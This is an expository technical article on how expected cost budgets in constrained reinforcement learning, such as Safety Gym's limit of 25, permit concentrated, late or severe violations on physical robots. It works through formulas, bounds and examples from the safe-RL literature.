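# What an expected cost budget permits on physical robots

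## The constraint and the robots it is meant to protect

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A four-legged robot learning to walk this way starts with more or less random leg movements, receives a number after each one that reflects how well it is walking, and over many attempts shifts towards movements that bring higher numbers. Along the way it stumbles, knocks its legs together and falls. Its designer can add a second number that marks these events, and limit how much of it the robot may collect on average. This limit is called an expected cost budget. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) describes it as the typical definition of safety in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that trains controllers under safety requirements.

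A robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into motor commands, often with some randomness. An *episode* is one trial, which runs from a start state until a time limit or an event that ends it, such as a fall. At each time step the robot receives a *reward*, say for keeping to the commanded speed, and a *cost*, a non-negative number that marks undesirable behaviour. The cost is often 1 or 0, and a time step with a cost above zero is a *violation*. The *episode cost* is the plain sum of the costs in one episode. A *discount factor* slightly below 1 makes later costs count for less, and the *budget*, written d, is the limit on the average. *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a simulated quadruped that tracks a commanded velocity under several separate costs, with a budget of 2 and a discount factor of 0.99.

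### The formula

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward, and one or more costs with their limits. The designer's problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} c_t\right]\le d$$

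The part before "subject to" is ordinary reinforcement learning, which seeks the policy π with the highest average reward. The rest is the safety requirement. The cost at time step t is c_t, and its weight γ^t is the discount factor γ raised to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 0 counts as 1, one at step 50 as 0.605, and one at step 100 as 0.366. The summation adds these weighted costs up to the last step, T. An episode with violations at exactly those three steps has an episode cost of 3 and a discounted sum of 1.97, just under a limit of 2.

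The symbol E denotes the average of that sum over every episode τ that the policy could produce, weighted by probability. Episodes differ because the robot starts from different states, the policy picks its actions partly at random, and the ground and motors never behave exactly the same way twice. The average is a single number for the whole policy, and the constraint compares it with d. A laboratory can only estimate this number from a finite batch of episodes. A robot with several costs has one such inequality for each.

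Papers define d differently, so the definition should be checked before comparing budgets. *TRC* (2023), a paper on an alternative that limits the worst episodes, states the standard problem with d/(1 − γ) on the right-hand side. At γ = 0.99, a d of 0.02 in that notation is the same limit as a d of 2 in the formula above.

### From queues to robots

The model predates its use on robots. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) set out a unified theory for a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others under limits, and for a finite number of states the problem reduces to a linear program. One chapter covers flow and service control in a single-server queue. Limiting an average makes sense for such traffic because an operator usually cares far more about mean delay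 than about any one late packet.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the model to neural-network policies with thousands of parameters. Their motivating example is a factory arm that learns to assemble a product and might damage itself, damage the plant or hurt people nearby, but their experiments were simulations of a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost of 1 at every time step outside a strip narrower than the circle. The budget was 10 for both the ant and the humanoid, with a discount factor of 0.995. In another task, the ant collected apples and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it failed to avoid, with a budget of 0.2.

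Most later papers took their cost limit, d, from a benchmark. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and supplied Safety Gym, a suite of 18 constrained environments in which a simulated robot moves through clutter. Each step has a cost of 0 or 1, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the constraint applies to the undiscounted sum of costs. Ray and colleagues set d to 25 in their own experiments, so a robot may commit a violation in one of every 40 steps on average. Safety Gym itself fixes no threshold, because they regarded that choice as the designer's. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept a limit of 25 in *Safety-Gymnasium*, an extended successor with more robots and 16 algorithms.

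When Ji and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid for speed with no constraint, its average cost was about 38 times the budget. One of the constrained algorithms reduced that to about three quarters of the budget and still earned 72% of the reward. Ji and colleagues leave the transfer to physical robots for future work. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, which appeared in the same year as *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), reports tests on real machines, with constrained walking controllers for six quadrupeds and one biped. Its main aim was to make engineering easier by using constraints to do what had previously required laborious tuning of the reward.

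### Why it became standard

Expected cost budgets are appealing largely because a cost has the same mathematical form as a reward, which *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives as a reason for their popularity. Reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a value function, the average discounted reward from a given state onwards, and an advantage function, the amount by which an action beats the policy's usual choice in that state. Both definitions still work when cost replaces reward. The code that trains one network to predict future reward can train a second to predict future cost. The same batch of episodes also yields a gradient for reward and another for cost, each giving the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to change that quantity.

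If reward and cost share a discount factor, the two value functions even merge into one:

$$V_{r-\lambda c} = V_r - \lambda V_c$$

for any weight λ. A constrained problem thus turns into an ordinary one with a penalised reward, provided that somebody finds the right λ. The identity holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Nothing so convenient is available in general for a limit on the probability of a fall (a chance constraint), on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes (conditional value at risk, or CVaR) or on every episode with probability one (an almost-sure constraint).

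There was also a practical argument for a budget. A designer who subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward has to guess its size, and Achiam and colleagues showed that training can fail if the guess is too low or too high. With a penalty of 1, their ant ignored the boundary and accumulated massive costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. With a budget, the designer states the desired outcome and the algorithm sets the penalty. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, illustrates this with a self-driving car that is penalized for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the penalty until the car meets it. That may be reasonable for the "fender-benders" in OpenAI's example, but it means that somebody has to choose a collision rate in advance, and that rate will normally be above zero.

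Two families of algorithm try to keep average cost within the limit d. A Lagrangian method improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost. After each batch of episodes, it raises λ in proportion to the excess of average cost over d, or lowers it (never below zero) if the average is under d. A trust-region method, such as Achiam and colleagues' constrained policy optimization (CPO), recomputes the penalty at every update. It estimates how reward and average cost respond to small changes in the policy and considers only changes small enough for those estimates to hold. Among those with a predicted average cost of at most d, it takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If there are none, it takes a step that only reduces cost. In the Safety Gym tests, the Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the budget and CPO mostly did not, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation error.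 Both families rely on the estimated mean cost and its gradient, and neither accounts for how widely costs vary between episodes.

A phrase common in this literature can hide that. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO as bounding the "worst-case constraint violation" at each update. What the bound covers is the average over episodes, in the worst case of approximation error; a single terrible episode is another matter. The bound is also loose. It lets the average discounted cost reach

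$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where δ is the permitted size of a policy change and ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute size, of the new policy's actions in any state. With the values that Achiam and colleagues used, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the added term is about 5,600 times ε. The discounted sum of a 0-or-1 cost can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 200. So unless ε is below roughly 0.035, the bound excludes nothing. The practical case for CPO rests on how it performs in tests.

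### Four choices in one inequality

Written out, the constraint does four things to the robot's behaviour before it delivers a verdict:

1. It averages over episodes, so cheap episodes can offset an expensive one.
2. It adds over time steps. Eckel and colleagues object that a sum of this kind treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.
3. It discounts, so a violation late in an episode weighs less than the same violation near the start. (The Safety Gym version skips this.)
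4. It compares the result with d, a number that means little without the scale of the cost and the length of the episode. A budget of 25 is a small fraction of 1,000 steps in Safety Gym and would be absurdly generous for the ant among its eight bombs.

### Falls, breakage and wear

How much this matters depends on what a cost represents on a physical robot. A walking robot can be damaged in at least three ways, and these behave differently.

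A legged robot can fall, losing the trial and scuffing its casing, then get up and continue, so a count of such falls is meaningful. Yet the work that set the standard mostly left falls out of the cost. In the apple-and-bomb task of Achiam and colleagues, a fall ended the ant's episode and subtracted 10 from its reward, the same amount that one apple added, while the constraint covered only bombs. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo, the four-legged robot in Safety Gym, so that even random actions should keep it upright. Safety Gym's costs come from events such as entering marked areas, touching fragile objects and pressing the wrong button.

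A physical robot can snap a leg or shatter a gearbox and become unusable, and no later episode with that robot makes up for the loss. Wachi and colleagues point out that conventional algorithms assume the learner can eventually get from any state to any other, and that this assumption fails where an agent cannot recover from a catastrophic action. In Safety Gym, collisions never put the robot out of use, because each episode runs its full 1,000 steps whatever the robot hits.

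*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) uses a form of the constraint that suits breakage better. A violation incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the expected cost is the probability of failure, with later failures discounted, and the budget d is the tolerated chance of failure per episode. A budget of 25 would forbid nothing under this scheme, because an episode's total cost cannot exceed 1.

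A robot can also wear out. Gears, bearings and cables degrade a little with every step of ordinary use, and usually no single step causes the failure, so a running total is a natural measure of wear, at least roughly. Some tasks in Safety-Gymnasium have a cost that builds up in a similar way, although Ji and colleagues do not present it as a model of wear. In these tasks, a robotic finger joint that can turn 20 degrees either way incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends more than 10 degrees from centre.

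## What averaging over episodes allows

Safety Gym uses episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 for each violation and a budget of 25. A policy that commits violations on exactly 25 steps of every episode meets this budget exactly. So does a policy that commits none in 39 episodes out of 40 and one at every step of the fortieth, because its mean cost is 1,000 divided by 40, which is also 25. The two policies call for quite different precautions, because a tester would see the first policy's faults in the first episode but could watch a long run of clean episodes from the second before the robot spent an entire episode in violation.

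*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a less extreme case with the same budget. If 90 episodes out of 100 cost nothing and the other 10 cost 100 each, the mean is 10. This is well within the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. A Lagrangian method would even lower its penalty on cost here, because it updates the penalty using only the difference between the mean and d.

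Better training may not prevent violations on individual trajectories. The constraint applies to the aggregate over start states and trajectories, so even a policy that solves the constrained problem perfectly can commit them, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) points out. In a safety theorem, "with high probability" may refer to chance in the learning process rather than to episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability in this sense, every policy its method selects during learning meets the budget. The budget still limits an average, so a single episode's cost may exceed d.

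### What the limit does guarantee

An expected budget does rule some things out, because costs are never negative. Let C be the episode cost and pick any threshold a above zero. Episodes that cost a or more contribute at least a times their probability to the mean, and the remaining episodes cannot pull it down, since each contributes zero or more. Therefore

$$d \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C] \;\ge\; a\,\Pr(C\ge a) \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \Pr(C\ge a)\;\le\;\frac{d}{a}$$

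This is Markov's inequality. For a budget of 25 it gives these limits:

| Episode cost | Largest possible share of episodes |
|---|---|
| 26 or more | 96% |
| 50 or more | 50% |
| 100 or more | 25% |
| 250 or more | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% |

In the first row, up to 25 of every 26 episodes can exceed the budget, as long as each exceeds it by a single step and the remaining one incurs no cost. None of these limits can be tightened without knowing more about the robot, because costs that equal a with probability d/a, and zero otherwise, reach the limit exactly. The last row is the case of the policy that fails completely in one episode out of 40. A real robot may be unable to produce such a lopsided distribution, but that would be due to its mechanics and task rather than the constraint.

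If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, setting a to 1 shows that the chance of any violation in an episode is at most d. This bound is informative only if d is below 1. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses it to keep a robot inside a safe region for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. This requirement is a chance constraint, and there is no straightforward way to optimise a policy against it when the robot's dynamics are unknown. The paper therefore limits the expected number of steps outside the region, which standard algorithms can handle, and proves that a limit of δ is enough. For a 99% chance of staying inside over 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.01 unsafe steps per episode, or one in every 100,000 steps. The usual budget of 25 per episode is 2,500 times as large.

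Such a limit can also be much stricter than the goal requires. Suppose a robot leaves the safe region in one episode out of 200 and then stays outside for 100 steps. Its chance of leaving is 0.5%, which meets a 1% target, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5, which is 50 times the limit. Wachi and colleagues therefore classify this substitution as a conservative approximation. The expected count equals the chance of leaving if the episode ends at the first violation, as in Berducci and Grosu's scheme, because the count can then only be 0 or 1.

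If costs cannot be negative, a budget of exactly zero constrains every episode, because a mean cost of zero implies that the probability of any positive cost is zero. Any positive budget leaves open how the cost is distributed across episodes.

### A two-action example

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a task small enough to work out by hand. A robot chooses between going left and going right. Going left earns a reward of 1, causes 1 unit of damage and returns the robot to the same choice. Going right ends the episode. The designer limits expected damage to c.

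A policy without memory goes left with the same probability p every time. The chance of exactly k left moves is p^k(1 − p), and the mean number is p/(1 − p). Setting this mean equal to c gives

$$p=\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c = 5, the robot goes left five times out of six. It exceeds 5 units of damage whenever its first six choices are all left, which has probability (5/6)^6, or about 0.335. So a third of all episodes exceed the number the designer wrote down. One in six has no damage at all, and about one in 38 has 20 units or more. (Markov's inequality would have allowed 20 or more in a quarter of episodes, so this distribution is a long way from the worst case.)

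A policy that goes left exactly five times and then right has the same average damage (5) and average return (5) as the previous policy, but no episode exceeds the limit. Most engineers would choose this one. The two policies tie in the constrained problem because its objective and constraint depend only on these averages.

The second policy has to keep track of its remaining budget, which Castellano and colleagues make part of the state. Standard theory treats such memory as unnecessary. Altman's book shows that, for constraints on expected sums, memoryless policies can match the averages of any other policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) sets out the argument for discounted sums. Average reward and average cost depend only on how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state. For any policy with memory, one can therefore build a memoryless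 policy that picks actions in the same proportions in each state and has the same average reward and cost.

The same construction works in the two-action task. The counting policy makes six decisions in every episode, five of them left and one right. Its memoryless copy therefore goes left with probability 5/6, which makes it the policy that exceeds the limit a third of the time. Both averages stay the same, but damage now varies from 0 to well over 20 per episode instead of always being 5. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the spread of costs, and anyone who relies on it to leave memory out of a robot's policy gives up control over that spread.

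### How the optimum uses the budget

In the two-action task, the erratic policy does only as well as the steady one. In tasks where more risk brings more reward, the best policy under an expected cost budget takes as much risk as the budget permits.

Suppose a walking robot can deliver a parcel by a safe route, which earns 5 and never leads to a fall, or by a fast route, which earns 10 on average and leads to a fall 10% of the time. The designer allows 0.02 falls per episode. If the robot takes the fast route with probability q, then

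$$\text{average reward}=5+5q,\qquad \text{average falls}=0.1\,q\le 0.02$$

The largest permitted q is 0.2, so the best policy takes the fast route in one episode out of five and earns 6. Always taking the safe route would be suboptimal because it would earn only 5, even though it would cause no falls. The designer may have meant 0.02 as a ceiling that the robot should stay well below if it can, but the optimal policy uses the whole budget.

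The same holds far beyond this example. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, show that if an optimal policy leaves part of a budget unused, it would still be optimal without that constraint. An optimal policy therefore uses all of any budget whose removal would allow a better policy. Trained policies can fall short of the optimum and leave some of the budget unused.

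The delivery robot has no risk of falling in four episodes out of five and a 10% risk in the fifth, which is five times the stated limit. If the same robot makes every delivery, those risks accumulate.

Penalising falls does not reliably produce this mixture. Each fall that the designer permits adds 50 units of reward, so the matching penalty λ is 50. At that penalty, the fast route is worth 10 − 50 × 0.1 = 5, the same as the safe route. With a slightly lower penalty, the best policy always takes the fast route and falls five times as often as the budget allows, while with a slightly higher one it always takes the safe route. At exactly 50, every mixture is equally good, including the two extremes, so maximising the penalised reward does not favour taking the fast route 20% of the time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that even with the correct λ, the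 penalised problem usually has other solutions, some of which do not solve the original problem.

### Why the optimum may need a coin toss

The need for randomness follows from the linear program that Altman used for problems with finitely many states. Its unknowns are the average frequencies of each action in each state. It has one equation per state, which requires the robot to leave that state as often as it arrives, and one per cost limit. Such a program has an optimum at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of equations. Each state the robot visits needs at least one positive unknown, because the robot must take some action there. That leaves only one positive unknown per cost limit for a second action in some state, where the robot chooses between the two at random.

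By Altman's theorem, as Zadorojniy and Shwartz restate it, some optimal policy needs at most K such extra actions when there are K constraints. An earlier paper, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996), proved a similar result for infinitely many states. With a single budget, the robot can therefore act deterministically in every state except one, where it chooses randomly between two actions. Within a certain range, changing the budget changes only the probabilities of those two actions. For example, if the delivery robot's limit were raised from 0.02 to 0.05 falls, it would take the fast route half the time and otherwise behave as before.

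A robot can make its random choice before it sets out instead of on the way. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a related result, that an optimal solution can be a single draw at the start among deterministic policies, with one more policy than there are constraints. For deliveries, this means drawing the careful policy with probability 0.8 and the fast one with probability 0.2. A company with five robots could also make the choice permanent, with four robots always taking the safe route and the fifth always taking the fast one. If all five made equally many deliveries, the fleet would still average 0.02 falls per episode. But the fifth robot would fall in a tenth of its episodes, and people living on its route would be exposed to that rate rather than the fleet average.

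*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that randomisation is hard to defend in engineering applications such as autonomous driving, because it raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. If the robot fell badly, an investigator who asked why it had taken the fast route that day would learn only that the route was chosen at random. But forbidding randomness lowers the delivery robot's reward from 6 to 5, and in general even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

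Tetteh and Fleming tested trained policies with the randomness switched off, so each policy always took its mean action. If a policy relies on randomness to stay within its budget, its average cost in such a test can differ from its average cost in training.

### Cheap episodes that did not happen

A deterministic policy can also meet the limit on average while exceeding it in some episodes. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected damage is 5 units. Before it chooses, the rover gets a sensor reading of tunnel A that is right 80% of the time.

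Tunnel A has an expected damage of 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. Both readings are equally likely, so a policy that always enters tunnel A averages 5 and meets the limit. Ho and colleagues show that this policy is optimal in a simplified version of the problem. The rover therefore drives into a tunnel with an expected damage of 8, above the limit, in half of all runs, even though a safe tunnel is open next to it. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

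The plan is hard to justify to anyone standing beside the rover. Once the sensor has read "rocky", the low-cost runs that offset this one are those in which it read "clear", and none of them is happening. If the rover replanned then with the same limit of 5, it would choose tunnel B.

The optimal plan therefore stops being optimal partway through. This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever point it has reached. Ordinary dynamic programming depends on that principle. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) had already found that the only optimal plan under limits on expected frequencies can violate the principle, and that limits on each individual path avoid the problem.

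Ho and colleagues propose to apply the limit again at every decision. Given what the rover has observed, its expected damage so far plus its expected future damage must not exceed 5. After a "rocky" reading, this rules out tunnel A. They also prove that, if any policy meets these requirements, some optimal policy is deterministic, so the rover no longer needs the coin toss. After a "clear" reading, the rover may still enter tunnel A, and in one out of five such runs it will meet rocks and take 10 units of damage, twice the limit. The stricter rule does prevent the rover from accepting expected damage above the limit in one situation because it expects little damage in others.

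### Averaging over start states

Episodes differ in where they begin as well as in what happens next, and the expected budget averages over both. Wachi and colleagues write it as an average over the distribution of start states. If ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and V_c(s) is the average cost of episodes that start there, the constraint is

$$\sum_s \rho(s)\,V_c(s)\;\le\; d$$

Suppose a quadruped has no violations from 95% of its start states, all on level ground, and an average cost of 20 from the other 5%, which are on a slope. Its mean cost is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so it meets a budget of 1, even though its average cost on the slope is 20 times that. This is worse than the bad luck in the two-action task because it is systematic. An owner who lives on a hill will see it day after day, and the overall mean doesn't show where the violations occur.

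Whether a policy meets the budget also depends on how often episodes begin in each starting state. If the same quadruped is moved to a site where half the episodes begin on a slope, its mean cost becomes 10 with the same policy. The optimal behaviour can change too. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example, restated here in terms of costs, in which a robot starts in a left or a right room and only the first step counts. Starting in the right room costs nothing. In the left room, staying put costs 1 and earns nothing, while moving to the right room costs 2 and earns a reward of 1. The budget is 1.

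If every episode starts on the left, the robot must always stay. If 80% do, it may move a quarter of the time, and if no more than half do, it may always move. The move costs 2 in all three cases, and how often the robot may make it depends entirely on the share of episodes that begin in another room. Zadorojniy and Shwartz hold the start distribution fixed throughout their analysis because the optimal policy generally depends on it.

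Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, regard averaging over episodes as a fatal flaw for safety-critical tasks. They require the expected cost from each start state, V_c(s), to stay within the budget d, except for starts from which no policy could meet that limit. For example, a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, and 40 metres from 20. If it starts closer to an obstacle than its stopping distance, it will crash whatever the policy does.

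One method replaces the single penalty λ with a neural network that outputs a penalty for each state. The ideal penalty is zero where the limit is easy to meet and moderate where the limit only just holds. Where no policy can meet the limit, the penalty keeps growing during training, so a very high output is also a sign that the limit can't be met from that state.

Ma and colleagues tested this on two Safety Gym tasks, with violations limited to 10% of steps, and called an episode dangerous if it exceeded that rate. In the task with a simulated car, a Lagrangian method with an ordinary average constraint stayed just within the limit, with violations on 9.8% of steps, but 47 of its 100 test episodes were dangerous. Feasible actor-critic had violations on 6.1% of steps and 8 dangerous episodes. In the other task, feasible actor-critic had 3 dangerous episodes, while the best average-constrained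 method had 52 and slightly exceeded the limit on average.

The reduction is large, but the separate limits may not account for all of it. Feasible actor-critic's average cost was less than two thirds of the budget, and a lower average alone would make some episodes safer. It also earned less reward than the Lagrangian method in the car task, 7.5 against 11.0. A comparison at equal average cost would show more clearly how much the separate limits contribute.

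One of the paper's theoretical claims also needs care. Under convexity assumptions, Ma and colleagues conclude that the best policy with a separate limit for each start state earns at least as much reward as the best policy with an average limit. But if every start state is feasible, it cannot earn more, because another of their theorems shows that any policy that meets the limit from each start state also meets it on average. The average limit therefore allows every policy that the separate limits allow. Separate limits should normally reduce reward somewhat, as they did in both Safety Gym tasks.

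Limits on V_c(s) also don't restrict how much the cost varies between episodes that begin in the same state, because V_c(s) is itself an average. Every episode of the two-action task begins in the same state, so a limit of 5 from that state is the same constraint as before. The memoryless policy still exceeds 5 units of damage in a third of episodes.

Training a separate penalty for each state has proved difficult. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the oscillations in feasible actor-critic to penalties that lag behind the policy and then overshoot. Representing the penalties with a neural network makes this worse, because raising the penalty near a hazard also raises it for safe states nearby. As the policy changes and the robot visits different states, the network can also lose valid penalties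 for states that are still dangerous. Zhang and colleagues add a squared penalty that responds to violations immediately and train the network towards a calculated target for each state.

They also tighten the requirement itself, so that the robot must stay within the safe region at every step from every start state. Their formulation assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. One way they express the requirement is to set a limit of zero on the discounted sum of violations from each start state, so an episode without violations cannot offset one with them.

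## What adding and discounting costs within an episode allows

The constraint reduces each episode to one number, the plain or discounted sum of its costs, and then averages these numbers across episodes. Very different episodes can have the same total, and a budget that permits one also permits the others.

### Scattered and consecutive violations

Suppose a quadruped's controller runs at 50 time steps a second, so an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds. If each step in violation adds 1 to the cost, a total of 25 could come from 25 isolated violations of 0.02 seconds each or from one unbroken half second. If the cost marks excessive motor current, the motor can cool between isolated violations but may overheat in the unbroken half second. If it marks hard foot strikes, 25 separate blows are probably worse than one long contact.

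Eckel and colleagues propose a metric that separates these cases, which they call expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode τ in a batch D, it takes the longest unbroken run of violations, m, and divides it by the episode's length, l. It keeps the highest value in the batch,

$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau}$$

and averages this over the batches collected in one part of training. The published results go a step further and average only the worst tenth of batches. In the example that introduces the metric, two paths past a forbidden disc have similar total costs, but the longest run of violations is 8 steps on one path and 3 on the other.

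Their tests included a simple task, Circle2D, in which an agent is drawn towards the centre of such a disc for 50 steps, with a cost limit of 5. On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, a method that limits the average cost of the worst half of episodes, both had violations on 11% of all training steps. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which corresponds to unbroken runs of about 10 and 25 steps. The real gap may be wider, because CPO's batches had ten episodes while WCSAC's had one, and a maximum over ten episodes tends to be higher than a single value.

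The same feature weakens another of their comparisons. In a Safety-Gymnasium task with a circular course, the Lagrangian method SAC-Lag had nearly twice the violation rate of TRPO-Lag, another Lagrangian method, but its EMCC was only about a third as high in the middle of training. TRPO-Lag had 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lag had one, which could account for part of the difference in EMCC.

EMCC describes how training went and is a poor guide to the final policy. After training on the hardest Circle2D level, WCSAC's policy had an average cost of 0.01, while CPO's averaged 8.28 and broke the limit. TRPO-Lag had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training, 0.19, because it had settled on driving straight through the disc. Crossing the disc took 9 consecutive steps out of 50 in every episode, which brought the cost to nearly twice the limit. Eckel and colleagues therefore advise reading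 EMCC together with the total cost, and both matter for a robot that trains on real hardware.

### A scrape and a crash

A cost of 0 or 1 records whether something happened but not how bad it was. In the locomotion tasks that Tetteh and Fleming tested, a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 at each time step on which it exceeds a speed limit, whether by 1% or by 100%. If reward rises with speed, a robot permitted 25 violations therefore gets the most reward from them by moving as fast as it can during all 25.

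Clipping has the same effect on a cost that starts out graded. Suppose a simulator measures contact force, and a designer caps the cost at 1 for any contact above 5 newtons, so that a scrape at 6 newtons and a collision at 600 have the same cost. Clipping can also hide simultaneous violations. Safety Gym limits the total cost to 1 per step. The navigation tasks in Tetteh and Fleming's tests add a separate 0-or-1 cost for each kind of violation, so a robot that commits two kinds at once incurs a cost of 2, though this cost doesn't reflect force either.

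Designers can weight costs by severity, as Ho and colleagues do when they charge their rover 10 units for a rocky tunnel, but weights inside a single sum also determine how many minor events can be traded for a serious one. If a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 50, a budget of 25 permits 25 scrapes in every episode, or no scrapes and a crash in every second episode. By Markov's inequality, the designer would have to charge 25,000 per crash to be sure of at most one crash in 1,000 episodes under the same budget.

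Training works poorly with a weight that large. At the permitted crash rate, about 90% of batches of 100 episodes contain no crash, and the penalty on cost gradually falls. A batch with a single crash has a mean cost of at least 250, ten times the budget, and the penalty rises sharply. A separate budget of 0.001 crashes per episode is better because it prevents the robot from offsetting more crashes with fewer scrapes, but crashes remain just as rare in the training data.

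A designer can also make the cost rise before a violation occurs. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone with a cost that rises slightly as the robot nears the edge of its safe region, which encourages it to keep its distance. Every unsafe state beyond the edge has the same cost.

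### A fall after nine seconds

Discounting makes the timing of a violation matter too. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 460 has a weight of 0.99^460, or about 0.0098. At 50 steps a second, step 460 comes just over nine seconds into the episode. A policy that falls at that step in every episode therefore meets a discounted budget of 0.01, although a designer might well read 0.01 as a 1% chance of falling.

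If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, the same budget of 0.01 permits the following:

| Time step of the fall | Seconds into the episode | Weight of the fall | Largest share of episodes with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.366 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.134 | 7.5% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.049 | 20% |
| 400 | 8 | 0.018 | 56% |
| 460 | 9.2 | 0.0098 | 100% |

A real robot could plausibly behave this way. A fast gait might heat a knee motor until its protection circuit cuts the power after nine seconds and the robot falls. The fall also ends the reward, but if reward has the same discount factor as cost, the rewards from step 460 onwards make up only about 1% of the discounted total for steady walking. So the constraint and the lost reward both do little to discourage this gait.

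Violations that do not end the episode can accumulate in the same way. A robot that commits no violations through step 460 and then one at every step from 461 through 1,000 has 540 violations and a discounted sum of 0.98.

### Discounting as a random stop

One way to make sense of these weights is to imagine that someone stops counting costs at a random moment. After each time step, the count continues with probability γ and stops for good with probability 1 − γ, whatever the robot is doing. The chance that it is still running at step t is then γ^t. If N is the last step counted,

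$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} c_t\right]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Pr(N\ge t)\,\mathbb{E}[c_t]=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[c_t]$$

The discounted sum is thus the expected undiscounted sum up to a random stop, and the mean number of steps counted is 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. Half the time, the count covers 69 steps or fewer. It reaches step 460 in about one episode in 100 and step 1,000 in about one in 23,000.

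Paternain and colleagues use this interpretation to connect fixed-length and discounted problems. Their formula has an extra factor of 1 − γ, which belongs to the chance of stopping at exactly step t, not the chance of still running at that step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) expresses the same idea as a weighted average of undiscounted sums over every possible episode length, with the most weight on the shortest.

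At 50 steps a second, a discounted limit with a factor of 0.99 would fairly describe a robot whose jobs ended at random after two seconds on average. Most robots work for longer. For a mean of one hour, or 180,000 steps, the factor would have to be about 0.999994. The mean also depends on the controller's rate, and at 200 steps a second a factor of 0.99 corresponds to only half a second.

### The discounted budget that would limit falls

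A discounted budget can still guarantee a low chance of falling if it is small enough. Let U_t be 1 if the robot is in violation at step t and 0 otherwise. The chance of any violation up to step T is at most the expected number of violations. Each violation in that period has a weight of at least γ^T, so the expected number is at most the discounted sum divided by γ^T:

$$\Pr(\text{any violation by step }T)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}U_t\right]\;\le\;\gamma^{-T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^tU_t\right]$$

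To keep the chance of a violation at or below δ, it is enough to set the discounted budget to δγ^T. Without knowing when violations occur, no larger budget will do, because they might all happen at step T. For a 1% chance over 1,000 steps, the budgets are:

| Discount factor | Weight of step 1,000 | Discounted budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.000043 | 0.00000043 |
| 0.995 | 0.0067 | 0.000067 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.0037 |
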